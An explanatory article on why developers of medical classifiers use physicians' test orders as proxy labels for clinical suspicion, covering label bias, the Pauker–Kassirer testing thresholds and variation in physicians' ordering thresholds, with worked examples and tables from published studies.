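# Physicians' test orders as a training label for clinical suspicion

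## Why doctors' test orders are used as labels

A test order is a physician's instruction that a patient undergo a diagnostic test, such as a blood test for HIV or a chest scan. Hospitals store these orders in electronic health records, mainly to get the tests done and billed. Developers of medical software train programs to pick out patients who may have a disease, and many of these programs need past examples in which a doctor suspected it. Doctors rarely write down their clinical suspicion, which is the probability they assign to a disease before testing, so developers use the test order as a sign that the doctor suspected the disease.

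Programs of this kind are classifiers, which take information about a patient and return a score, usually between 0 and 1, in answer to a yes-or-no question. Developers build many of them by supervised training, which *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) describes as training on data with "ground-truth" labels. A label is the recorded answer for one past patient, 1 for yes or 0 for no. The training procedure compares each score with the patient's label and adjusts the program's internal settings to bring the two closer. After many rounds, the program can score new patients whose answers are not yet known.

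If training goes well, the score approximates the share of similar past patients whose label was 1. This is true whatever the label records, and no step in training would reveal that the label was a poor choice. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) argued in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that medicine is especially exposed to this problem. Health data measure both the outcome and the inputs imperfectly, so a model can reproduce and even magnify errors of human judgment.

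In *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) use "target" for what a study claims to predict and "label" for the classification that testing, coding or paperwork actually produced. A proxy label is a recorded quantity that developers train on in place of the one they want to predict. Often they have no choice, because the quantity they want may be "difficult or impossible to measure" (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024, *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*).

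### Disease, suspicion, order and result

A label might record several different things about a patient, as this invented case illustrates. A man of 45 comes to a clinic with shingles and has lost six kilograms without trying. His disease status, Y, is 1 if he has HIV and 0 if he does not. His doctor thinks the chance that he has it is about one in ten. This probability is her suspicion, h = 0.1, and she does not write it down. She then orders an HIV serology, a blood test for antibodies to the virus, so the test order, T, is 1. Two days later the laboratory reports a negative result.

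The test result can differ from Y, the patient's actual infection status, because antibodies take weeks to appear. A man who caught the virus ten days ago can test negative while Y = 1. We also can't infer h, the physician's suspicion, from T, whether a test was ordered, because physicians differ in how much suspicion they require before they order one. A colleague with the same one-in-ten suspicion might have treated the shingles and waited, leaving T = 0 and no result. A hospital that tests everyone on admission would record T = 1 even for patients whom nobody suspected of being infected.

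The doctor also based her estimate on information that was not in the record, such as the man's pallor or his pause when she asked about partners. Here x is the recorded information that a classifier receives, such as age, weight, diagnosis codes and perhaps the text of the notes, and z is the private information that the physician had but the classifier does not get. A classifier that processes free text has a larger x than one limited to codes. This difference matters a good deal for HIV because standard codes rarely capture stigmatised behavioural risks, as Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez (2026) point out in *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes*.

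The doctor used both x and z to arrive at h, and h led her to order the test, so T contains some information about z, which is a large part of its appeal as a label. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same point about clinical actions in general, which can encode a clinician's experience-based recognition that structured records capture poorly.

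### What a health record keeps of a suspicion

Clinicians' first awareness of a problem is hard to observe directly, so Yang and colleagues compare recorded events that might stand in for it. A note such as "suspected bile leak" comes closest to the thought. But clinicians write such notes inconsistently and sometimes late, and software that extracts them from free text makes mistakes. Treatment is better defined, though by the first antibiotic dose the doctor is usually well past suspecting. Diagnosis codes are standardised and easy to extract, but staff may assign them days after the event. An order for a blood culture or an abdominal scan has a clearer timestamp than a note and may precede treatment, but it may come from a screening protocol rather than suspicion.

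Billing codes also mix suspicion with disease. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Research Suggests Use of Billing Codes to Find Diagnoses*, researchers who checked 28,600 patients with a code for hernia found a hernia in only 36% of them. Physicians probably enter the code when they see someone for a possible hernia, and it stays in the record after the examination rules one out. A test order at least records unambiguously that someone requested a particular test at a particular time.

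There is also evidence that sicker patients are tested more. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia by ASA class, the grade that anaesthetists give to a patient's general health. Patients in class 4, who have severe and life-threatening illness, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1. This only weakly supports reading any single order as a sign of suspicion, because doctors also test very sick patients repeatedly to monitor conditions they already know about. The biases in laboratory data listed in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* include more frequent testing as disease becomes more severe, and the fact that doctors often order tests because they suspect something. The second bias is a problem for researchers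 who want the laboratory values, but it is the signal needed to infer suspicion from test orders.

### The price of better labels

Developers could instead have experts read the records or ask the doctors, but both are slow. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers independently read the full records of 113 patients to determine when physicians had first suspected each patient's rare disease, and a senior specialist settled their disagreements. *A Scalable Workflow to Build Machine Learning Classifiers with Clinician-in-the-Loop* (2022) describes a project on 58,976 intensive-care admissions in which the researchers judged diagnosis codes too flawed to serve as the reference answer, and clinicians labelled 200 of the records by hand, about one in 300.

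Even with more money, chart reviewers can find only what someone recorded, and in the example above, the order was the only trace of the suspicion. Reviewers also bring their own habits, and Cross and colleagues warn that expert labels may reflect cognitive biases or substandard care.

Researchers could ask physicians to report h directly, but clinics do not have time for this during consultations, and answers given afterwards may be biased by hindsight because the doctor may already know the result. Self-ratings also seem to depend heavily on the circumstances in which doctors give them. In a trial by Chen and colleagues, 76 physicians each diagnosed five written cases and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Some had only internet search, while others could also consult the team's diagnostic model, RaDaR. Among the cases that physicians got wrong, confidence was high or very high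 in 27.1% with search alone and in 65.9% with RaDaR. This is indirect evidence, since the trial measured confidence in a finished diagnosis rather than suspicion before a test.

Collecting test orders takes only a database query. Morales-Sánchez and colleagues used requests for HIV serology to label 13,642 patients without manual annotation. Yang and colleagues want evaluators to do more than trust such proxies, but they accept that manual review can be limited to a validation sample chosen in advance.

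### How orders enter labels

In the simplest case, the test order itself is the label that a model learns to predict. Morales-Sánchez and colleagues trained a classifier on clinical notes from a hospital near Madrid to identify patients whom doctors suspected of having HIV. They counted a patient as suspected if a doctor had requested an HIV serology. To exclude routine administrative requests, they kept only patients who also had one of the conditions that European guidance treats as a reason to test. That left 2,072 suspected patients, of whom 172 tested positive, a yield (the share of ordered tests that come back positive) of 8.3%. The researchers state that their label reflects suspicion, not confirmed infection, and that the threshold for ordering varies among physicians. They use the test order (T) as a proxy for the doctor's suspicion (h). Using the same data as a proxy for actual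 infection (Y) would require a much stronger assumption.

An order can also determine which patients have a result to learn from, a situation that researchers call selective labels. For example, a developer who wants to predict low ferritin, a protein whose blood level indicates the body's iron stores, can train only on patients whose ferritin someone chose to measure. *Using Machine Learning to Develop Smart Reflex Testing Protocols* (2023) reports that ferritin results are "missing not at random", meaning that whether a value is missing depends on what it would have been. The ferritin levels of measured patients are therefore not representative of all patients.

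Much larger models have the same dependence. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) describes RAVEN, which was trained on the records of about 1.29 million patients at NYU Langone Health to predict every event recorded at a patient's next visit. Those events include laboratory results, which are recorded only if someone ordered the test. A model trained this way therefore has to predict doctors' ordering habits as well as patients' illnesses.

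Finally, test orders are dated, so they can help show when a doctor first suspected a disease. The reviewers working with Chen and colleagues looked for the first visit at which the notes named the patient's rare disease. Failing that, they accepted an order for a highly specific test. A request for antibodies to *Bartonella henselae*, the bacterium behind cat-scratch disease, counted as suspicion of that disease. Whole-genome sequencing did not count, because it does not point to any one disease. By this measure, RaDaR listed the correct diagnosis before the doctors suspected it in 61.06% of patients, with an average lead of 1.62 visits across the group. A delay of one visit between suspecting the disease and ordering a test would account for more than half of that lead. Chen and colleagues used the dates to evaluate a finished model, but researchers also use such dates to build training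 labels, most prominently in sepsis, where common definitions rely on the time of a blood culture.

### Measuring a classifier against its label

Developers test a finished classifier on patients whose data they kept out of training. One of the two measures that recur in this literature is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns hospital staff of sepsis, the developer reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Yang and colleagues report that outside researchers measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations, which means the model ranked more than a third of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order.

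AUROC depends only on the order in which patients rank. Halve every score and it does not change, although a patient who used to score 0.8 now scores 0.4. Calibration is the measure that would register the difference. A classifier is calibrated if, among patients with a score of 0.2, 20 in every 100 have a label of 1, and likewise at every other score:

P(label = 1 | score = p) = p

Neither measure tests the label itself, so a classifier can do well on both and still be wrong about what its users care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) made this problem widely known. It studied a commercial program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their health costs, and found that the predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients,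 so at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Mhasawade and colleagues call this label bias. The relation between the proxy and what it stands for differs between groups, and evaluating against the proxy masks the harm. Orders can also mislead when groups don't differ. In the Madrid data, 15.2% of patients carry the label "suspected", while 1.3% have a positive HIV test. A score perfectly calibrated to the orders would average about 0.15 in that population, about twelve times the rate of known infection. A doctor who read it as the probability of HIV would be badly misled, and testing the classifier against the orders would not reveal the error.

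## How suspicion becomes a test order

A doctor who suspects a disease can leave the patient untreated, treat at once, or order a test and use the result to decide whether to treat. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out two levels of suspicion that determine which choice is best. Below the lower one, the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the test-treatment threshold, she should treat without testing. The test is worth ordering only when her suspicion falls between the two.

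### Deriving the two thresholds

The model compares the average harm that each choice would cause at a given suspicion h. It needs two facts about the test. Sensitivity, s, is the share of patients with the disease who test positive, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of patients without it who test positive. The model also needs three harms, measured on a common scale. B is the benefit of treatment, which a patient with the disease loses if nobody treats him. C is the risk of treatment, which a patient without the disease bears for nothing. R is the risk of the test itself and can include its cost. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, gives the average harm of each choice, which in these symbols is:

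- Withhold treatment: hB
- Treat at once: (1 − h)C
- Test, and treat if positive: h(1 − s)B + (1 − h)fC + R

The third line has three parts because a test can do harm in three ways. It misses some patients with the disease, leads to needless treatment for some healthy patients, and exposes everyone who takes it to the risk of the test itself.

At the testing threshold, withholding and testing are equally harmful:

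hB = h(1 − s)B + (1 − h)fC + R

Subtracting h(1 − s)B from both sides leaves hsB = (1 − h)fC + R, and solving for h gives

testing threshold = (fC + R) / (sB + fC)

At the test-treatment threshold, treating and testing are equally harmful. Setting (1 − h)C equal to the harm of testing and solving in the same way gives

test-treatment threshold = ((1 − f)C − R) / ((1 − s)B + (1 − f)C)

Take a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. Let the treatment have a risk of 1 and a benefit of 10, and let the test have a risk of 0.1. The testing threshold is then 0.2/9.1, or about 2.2%, and the test-treatment threshold is 0.8/1.9, or about 42%. The average harms at four levels of suspicion are:

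| Suspicion | Withhold | Test | Treat | Least harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.99 | Withhold |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.90 | Test |
| 30% | 3.00 | 0.47 | 0.70 | Test |
| 60% | 6.00 | 0.74 | 0.40 | Treat |

If no test existed, the doctor would treat whenever her suspicion exceeded a single threshold, C/(B + C), which is 9.1% here. Testing is pointless when her suspicion is so low or so high that neither result would move it across this threshold. At a suspicion of 1%, a positive result would raise the probability of disease only to 8.3%, so she still would not treat. At 60%, a negative result would lower it only to 14%, so she would treat anyway.

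The test's own risk narrows the range further. A test with no risk or cost would be worth ordering at any level of suspicion between 1.1% and 47%. As the test's risk, R, grows, the thresholds move closer together, and they meet at 9.1% when R is about 0.73. A riskier test would not be worth ordering at any level of suspicion.

### Why more suspicion can mean fewer orders

If every doctor followed the model with these values, an order would mean that the doctor's suspicion was between 2.2% and 42%. The absence of an order would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that she thought the patient was healthy or that she was already treating the patient. The chance of an order would rise with suspicion and then fall.

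*Advantages and Limitations of Anticipating Laboratory Test Results* (Mohammad, Theisen-Toupal and Arnaout, 2014) notes, for example, that a target-shaped rash makes Lyme disease so likely that doctors should not order the blood test. A classifier trained on orders for that test could therefore learn to give low scores to the most obvious cases. With HIV, doctors order the test however sure they are, because they do not start lifelong treatment without a positive result.

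Hospital doctors also test and treat at the same time, which the model does not account for. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a heart attack patient's first-day bill, which includes two tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and treatment with aspirin and heparin. Where doctors commonly test and treat together, test orders do not necessarily become rarer at high suspicion.

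There is some evidence that physicians' choices roughly follow the pattern Pauker and Kassirer described. In *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015) showed 200 clinicians written cases in which they randomly varied the probability of disease. The clinicians chose whether to rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. For acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart, the US physicians' estimated thresholds were 3.8% for testing and 76% for treatment. For influenza they were 4.5% and 55%, although the Swiss physicians' testing threshold was 32%. The results for two of the five conditions were hard to interpret, perhaps because the cases were badly worded. The clinicians were also told the probability of disease, which doctors have to estimate themselves when they see patients.

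Doctors' treatment thresholds can be far from the calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of the level of suspicion at which clinicians would treat tuberculosis if no further test were available. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and the drugs mostly put the threshold at 2–3%. When asked directly, health professionals in Rwanda put it at 52.5%, and those in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh put it at 25%.

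De Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians regret a death caused by unnecessary treatment more than a death from untreated disease. In the Rwandan study, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. In the South Asian study, including them did not raise it, so regret can't be the whole explanation.

*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015) includes regret in its model of test ordering. In the model, a doctor orders a test at a lower level of suspicion than the standard formula recommends if they would regret missing a disease much more than treating a patient needlessly. The paper's example, a decision about a prostate biopsy, shows how regret could change ordering but not how often it does.

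Thresholds also depend on how ill the patient is. One study that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed gave clinicians written cases of possible tuberculosis in patients with HIV. The researchers estimated treatment thresholds from the answers and then calculated the testing range for a rapid molecular test. For a stable hospital patient with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, the range was 8.2% to 97%. For an unstable one, it was 0.08% to 23%. A doctor with a suspicion of 50% would test the first patient and treat the second immediately. At 5%, she would test only the unstable patient. Because the same suspicion can lead to an order or to none, a classifier given only the orders cannot directly separate the doctor's suspicion from the urgency of the case.

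### Orders without suspicion

In the threshold model, a doctor orders a test only when the result could change the treatment. Much testing in practice has other purposes. *Exploration of reasons for primary care testing (the Why Test study)*, a UK-wide audit from 2023, found that symptoms or the search for a diagnosis were the main reason for testing in 43.2% of 2,572 patients. Another 30.1% had tests to monitor a known disease, and 10.1% to monitor a medicine.

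The audit suggests that if developers tried to remove routine orders by keeping only the kinds of order that often give abnormal results, they would favor monitoring of existing disease over tests prompted by a new suspicion. Results were abnormal more often in monitoring (56.4%) than in testing for symptoms (42.0%), because the monitored patients were already ill.

Protocols also produce orders, as when a clinic requires certain blood tests at every annual review of a diabetic patient. Doctors can also accept an order set, a prepared bundle of orders for a common complaint such as chest pain, with a single click. The heart attack patient's first-day bill lists ten kinds of laboratory test, including blood cultures. A doctor may have suspected an infection as well, since the bill also includes an antibiotic, or the cultures may have come with an order set. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues acknowledge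 that they can't tell which individual charges came from a physician's expertise. They can only infer that a pattern is routine from how often it occurs.

Fear of complaints and lawsuits is another motive. For *Defensive testing in Dutch family practice* (1997), 16 family physicians spent a year recording every episode of care in which they ordered a laboratory test or a scan, 8,897 in all. They noted their clinical reasons for each order and whether they had acted defensively, and reported some defensive motive in 27% of orders. Defensive motives were much more common when they wanted to exclude a disease or reassure a patient than when they wanted to confirm a diagnosis, and defensive tests generally found fewer abnormalities. Since the physicians were judging their own motives, the true share may be higher.

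According to *Trends and between-Physician Variation in Laboratory Testing*, earlier research has linked test ordering to time pressure and to how well a physician tolerates uncertainty. Some physicians assume that routine testing saves time, and payment for each service may encourage overuse.

### Suspicion without an order

A doctor may also suspect a disease but not test for it, often because the patient is frail. Suppose a frail patient would gain only a tenth as much from treatment as the patient in the worked example, so B is 1. With the other values unchanged, the testing threshold in the threshold model rises from 2.2% to 20%. A doctor with a suspicion of 10% would then order the test for a robust patient but not for the frail one. If the patient could not benefit from treatment at all, no level of suspicion would justify the test.

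Patients can also refuse a test, and whether the record then contains an order depends on whether the doctor entered it before asking them. Some patients can't provide the sample a test needs. De Rooij and colleagues mention people with suspected tuberculosis who can't cough up enough sputum.

Cost and limited capacity have much the same effect as a larger R. De Rooij and colleagues note that where tests are scarce, a doctor may reasonably wait and see when her suspicion is only just above the testing threshold. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, add that some tests are unavailable in the evening or at weekends, and cite dozens of studies in which cancer patients who lived far from treatment centres were screened less often.

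These gaps do more damage because they aren't random across patients. Frailty is related to age, and distance depends on address, and a classifier can often get age and address from the record. It can learn that frail or remote patients get fewer orders, and a user who treats its score as a measure of suspicion would conclude that doctors worry about them less.

### Asking physicians what they suspected

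The direct way to check the link is to ask doctors what they suspect as they order the test. *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management* (Houben, van der Weijden and colleagues, 2010) did this with 87 primary care physicians in the south of the Netherlands. Each physician was asked to include the first 25 adults for whom they ordered laboratory tests. On a short form, the physicians chose their most important reason for ordering from a list of nine and answered the question "Do you suspect that the patient has a disease?" on a five-point scale. When the results arrived, they filled in a second form about how they interpreted them.

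Of 1,775 patients, 1,253 (71%) had tests for diagnostic reasons. The rest had them for screening, check-ups of known conditions or other purposes. Among patients tested for diagnostic reasons who had results, physicians wanted to exclude a disease in 62%, to reassure the patient or respond to a request in 20%, and to confirm a diagnosis in 19%. In the UK audit, patient request was the main reason for only 1.5% of patients, but that audit had no separate category for reassurance.

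The next table sets the physicians' stated suspicion against the results. The third column follows from the counts that Houben and colleagues report.

| "Do you suspect a disease?" | Share of patients | Share with at least one abnormal result | Abnormal results that the physician read as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely not | 10% | about 50% | 66% |
| Probably not | 33% | about 55% | 67% |
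| Maybe | 29% | about 64% | 45% |
| Probably yes | 22% | about 70% | 31% |
| Definitely yes | 6% | about 70% | 20% |

So in 43% of these patients, the physician ordered tests while thinking that the patient probably or definitely did not have the disease. Many of these orders are compatible with the threshold model, because "probably not" could mean a suspicion of 5%, which is above the testing threshold in the worked example. "Definitely not" is harder to reconcile with the model, and reassurance is the more likely explanation. A developer who labels all tested patients as "suspected" would apply that label to many patients whose doctors would have said they didn't suspect disease.

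The share of abnormal results rose only modestly with stated suspicion. The five answers would have an AUROC of about 0.58 as a score for predicting an abnormal result. This is partly because the physicians ordered an average of 9.9 tests per patient, and a single value outside the laboratory's normal range counted as an abnormal result. Houben and colleagues cite a screening programme in which eight blood tests produced at least one abnormal result in 20.6% of healthy people. The physicians' suspicions might have been much more accurate if the researchers had checked for the particular disease each physician had in mind.

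Using the doctor's final diagnosis as the label doesn't avoid the problem, because a physician's reading of a result still reflects the suspicion she had before the test. The last column of the table shows that physicians who had expected no disease usually dismissed an abnormal result, while those who had expected disease rarely did. This may be sensible, since a slightly abnormal value means less in a patient who is probably healthy. The abnormalities in low-suspicion patients may also have been milder.

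Houben and colleagues studied only patients for whom a physician had ordered tests. Their figures show how strongly doctors suspected disease in those patients, but not how many other patients raised the same level of suspicion and left without a test. A developer would need to know that number before treating T = 0 as a sign that the doctor didn't suspect disease.

Suspicion may also be a poor guide to disease. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), practitioners estimated the probability of disease in four written primary care cases, including a 35-year-old smoker with fever and a productive cough and a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or specific risk factors for breast cancer. Resident physicians, attending physicians, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants all gave higher estimates than the evidence supported,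 both before and after a test. A doctor who doubled every probability and ordered tests at an estimated risk of 2.2% would be testing patients whose real risk was only 1.1%. Inflated estimates may still rank patients correctly by risk.

Clinicians' probability estimates also depend on how researchers present the information. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024) cites an experiment in which clinicians estimated how a test result changed the probability of disease. Their estimates were successful 8% of the time when they received the test's sensitivity and specificity, 34% when they received likelihood ratios, and 73% when they saw a graph. Replacing test orders with questionnaires would therefore not give developers a clean label.

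### What the timing of an order reveals

Orders can still be informative even though many have little to do with suspicion. Agniel and colleagues tested this on the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 272 common laboratory tests, they compared the test's result with the circumstances of the order as predictors of whether the patient was alive three years after the study period. The circumstances included the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind.

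The mere presence of an order was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22. Those 22 included cholesterol tests and others that the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. An order can therefore indicate good health, or at least that the patient was well enough to attend a check-up.

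The researchers then built models to predict survival from either the results or the timing of tests. For 174 tests, at least one of the two improved on predictions from age, sex and race, and timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of these (68%). Much of that advantage came from repeat testing. When the models used two consecutive tests, the interval between them was the best single predictor for 36% of tests, and the value of the result was best for 27%. When they used only one test, the value was best for 43% and the hour of the day for 42%.

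Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived less often than patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm. Survival was 85.4% for patients with normal counts at 4 am, compared with 93.0% for those with abnormally low counts and 91.4% for those with abnormally high counts at 4 pm. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. In their view, an order at that hour reflects the physician's experience and intuition.

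That reading is plausible, but hospital routine could produce the same pattern. Early-morning tests come disproportionately from patients already in hospital, where a ward may draw everyone's blood before the morning round without anyone suspecting anything new. The researchers checked this and found that the clinical setting explained some of the association, but not all of it. They also note that some laboratory values vary naturally over the day, so the hour of a test may carry biological information too.

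The study's outcome was death within three years, which reflects general health. The study is therefore strong evidence that orders contain information about how sick a patient is, but much weaker evidence that they show suspicion of a particular disease. The 272 tests did not include HIV tests, which the researchers had removed for privacy.

### Predicting outcomes from clinicians' actions

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could predict hospital patients' outcomes from what staff had done, without any measurements of the patients' bodies. They used billing records from 42.9 million hospitalisations at 973 US hospitals. The records listed tests, drugs and procedures but no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. The model also received basic facts such as age, insurance and type of admission, and made its predictions at the end of the first calendar day.

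The researchers compared its AUROC with published results for models trained on full electronic records:

| Outcome | Billing records | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

They concluded that models of this kind may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", detecting a suspicion that the doctor has already acted on. *Behind the paper*, the summary that accompanied the study, gives the troponin test as an example. Doctors order it when they already suspect a heart attack, so a model that uses the order can predict heart attacks accurately without giving the doctor new information. It can even mislead her, because it may keep rating the patient as high-risk after the test comes back normal and she rules out a heart attack.

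The billing model was at a disadvantage. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm, it had half an hour of data, while the full-record models had 24 hours. It also had to work across 973 hospitals, whereas the full-record models were tuned to two. But the gap in predicting death is larger than it looks, because the billing model ranked 11% of pairs wrongly, more than twice the full-record models' 5%.

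Clinicians' suspicion also may not account for all of the model's performance. Age, insurance, admission type and similar details provided most of the predictive signal before any charges were added. The charges themselves include treatments and types of room as well as tests, and a drug or a monitored bed usually reflects a later stage of a doctor's thinking than a test order. A similar AUROC also doesn't prove that the full-record models relied on the same information. Because clinicians act on what they measure, a model trained on the measurements alone could reach a similar score, but the researchers did not train one.

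Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues compared two models on patients admitted with a heart attack. One was trained on all hospitalisations and the other only on heart attack patients. The specialised model predicted outcomes better, although it was trained on far fewer cases. The researchers think the general model was worse at inferring what clinicians were thinking, because the same action can mean different things in different contexts.

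## Differences between physicians in when they order tests

Physicians who see similar patients order tests at very different rates. Duddy and Wong (2018), in *Explaining variations in test ordering in primary care*, describe significant variation across many tests and health systems. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016), in *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, found that the tenth of US emergency department physicians who ordered chest scans least often scanned 1.7% of their patients, while the tenth who ordered them most often scanned 8.2%. Obermeyer and Mullainathan (2018), in *Are We Over-Testing?*, found that doctors differed more than twofold in how often they tested similar patients for a heart attack. The gap isn't always this large. For abdominal pain scans, *Emergency department computed tomography use for non traumatic abdominal pain* cites one study in which physicians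 hardly differed and another that found the opposite.

A developer who trains on a hospital's orders usually pools all its physicians. What the pooled label measures depends on why they differ.

### Lower thresholds or less skill

A physician may order more tests than a colleague because she has a lower ordering threshold, meaning she is willing to test at a lower level of suspicion. She may also order more because she has less diagnostic skill, meaning she is worse at telling patients who have the disease from those who don't, and so tests many healthy patients by mistake.

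An ROC curve shows both a physician's threshold for testing and her skill. It plots the share of diseased patients she would test against the share of healthy patients she would test, at every threshold she might use. If she lowers her threshold, she moves up and to the right along her curve, because she tests more of both groups. A more skilled physician has a higher curve, because she tests a larger share of diseased patients while testing the same share of healthy ones. The area under a physician's curve is the AUROC of her suspicions.

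Suppose three physicians, Lund, Marsh and Novak, each see 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. Lund and Marsh are equally good at judging who has it (AUROC 0.90), but Marsh orders the test at a lower level of suspicion. Novak is worse at judging who has it (AUROC 0.72).

| Physician | Diseased patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Total orders | Yield | Diseased patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
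| Lund | 70 | 90 | 160 | 44% | 30 |
| Marsh | 83 | 180 | 263 | 32% | 17 |
| Novak | 54 | 209 | 263 | 21% | 46 |

Marsh and Novak both order more tests than Lund and have a lower yield, so they look alike on both measures. They differ in how many patients they miss. Marsh misses fewer than Lund, as she must if the two share a curve. Novak misses more than Lund despite testing more, which no change of threshold could cause. But a health record seldom shows who was missed, because nobody tested those patients.

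Where researchers know every patient's disease status, they can measure skill and threshold separately. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* (2026) compared six examiners who used ultrasound to judge whether disease in a salivary gland was malignant. It measured skill as d′, the distance between an examiner's typical impressions of malignant and benign cases, in standard deviations. The examiners' d′ ranged from 0.83 to 2.52, which corresponds to AUROCs of about 0.72 to 0.96 if impressions follow bell curves of equal width. In this small group, the two least skilled examiners also had the lowest thresholds for calling a case malignant.

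### Scans for pulmonary embolism

Abaluck and colleagues had to separate differences in testing thresholds from other differences between physicians without knowing which untested patients had the disease. They studied CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lung, usually by a blood clot. Its symptoms, such as chest pain and shortness of breath, are common and have many other causes. Doctors rarely treat an embolism without a scan, even in high-risk patients, so they should not order scans less often when suspicion is high.

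The data were 1.9 million emergency visits between 2000 and 2009 by patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for people over 65. More than 6,600 physicians saw an average of 284 of these patients each. The researchers left out patients with conditions such as trauma or chest cancer, which might have been another reason to order the same scan. Physicians scanned 3.8% of the remaining patients. Insurance claims don't contain scan results, so the researchers counted a scan as positive if the hospital then admitted the patient with a diagnosis of pulmonary embolism. By that measure, 6.9% of scans were positive.

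They first compared each physician's scanning rate with her yield. Physicians who scanned the most had the lowest yields. If these physicians had scanned more because their patients were at higher risk, their scans should have come back positive more often. The result fits a difference in thresholds, although Novak's row in the table shows that poor skill can produce the same pattern.

The researchers then built a model in which a physician orders a scan if

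q = xβ + α + η > τ

Here q is the patient's chance of a positive scan, xβ is the part of it that the patient's recorded information predicts, and η is the part due to what the physician sees but the claims do not record. α is the average risk of a physician's patients, and τ is her threshold. Orders alone reveal only the difference α − τ. A physician with riskier patients and one with a lower threshold can produce the same orders, so a classifier trained on orders alone cannot tell the two apart.

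Abaluck and colleagues estimated each physician's threshold for ordering a scan from the results of the scans she only just decided to order. If a physician scans every patient with more than a 4% chance of a positive result, about 4% of her borderline patients will test positive, so a higher rate among borderline patients indicates a higher threshold. The researchers counted as borderline the tenth of scanned patients who were least likely to be scanned, given their recorded information. For physicians with no such patients, they inferred the threshold from the relation between scanning and the share of positive results among other physicians.

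The average threshold was 5.6%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points after correction for statistical noise. When the researchers simulated the same physicians with identical thresholds, the relation between scanning and yield mostly reversed, and those who scanned more found more embolisms per scan. Thresholds were 0.7 points higher for physicians with ten more years of experience and 0.4 points lower in regions with 10% higher medical spending. The rank of a physician's medical school and whether the hospital was for-profit made no significant difference. Together, the recorded characteristics explained only a small part of the variation in thresholds.

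These thresholds are chances of a positive scan, which is not the same as suspicion of disease, because some positive scans are wrong. The only estimate of the false-positive rate that the researchers could find was 4%. If the scan also detects 90% of embolisms, a 5.6% chance of a positive result means that the chance of an embolism is just 1.9%:

0.9h + 0.04(1 − h) = 0.056, so h = 0.019

The average physician may therefore have been scanning patients whom she thought had about one chance in fifty of an embolism.

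Even this reading assumes that physicians judged risk correctly on average. Abaluck and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a physician who is willing to test low-risk patients from one who overestimates her patients' risk. Their "threshold" therefore combines willingness to test with any general tendency to overestimate risk, and only willingness to test is a threshold in the Pauker and Kassirer model.

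The method also assumes that the private part of the risk, η, varies equally widely for every physician. Differences in skill would violate this, because a more discerning physician sees larger differences between patients who look alike in the claims. The researchers therefore ran a version that let the spread of η differ between physicians, using half of the physicians and fewer patient characteristics to keep the computation manageable. The standard deviation of thresholds was 5.1 points, compared with 3.9 in the basic model with the same characteristics. Skill differences had not created the variation in thresholds, which is good evidence against the Novak explanation as long as skill shows up as a wider spread of η. But η can also vary more widely because a physician's patients are more varied or because she makes more erratic decisions, and the model can't separate these causes from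 skill.

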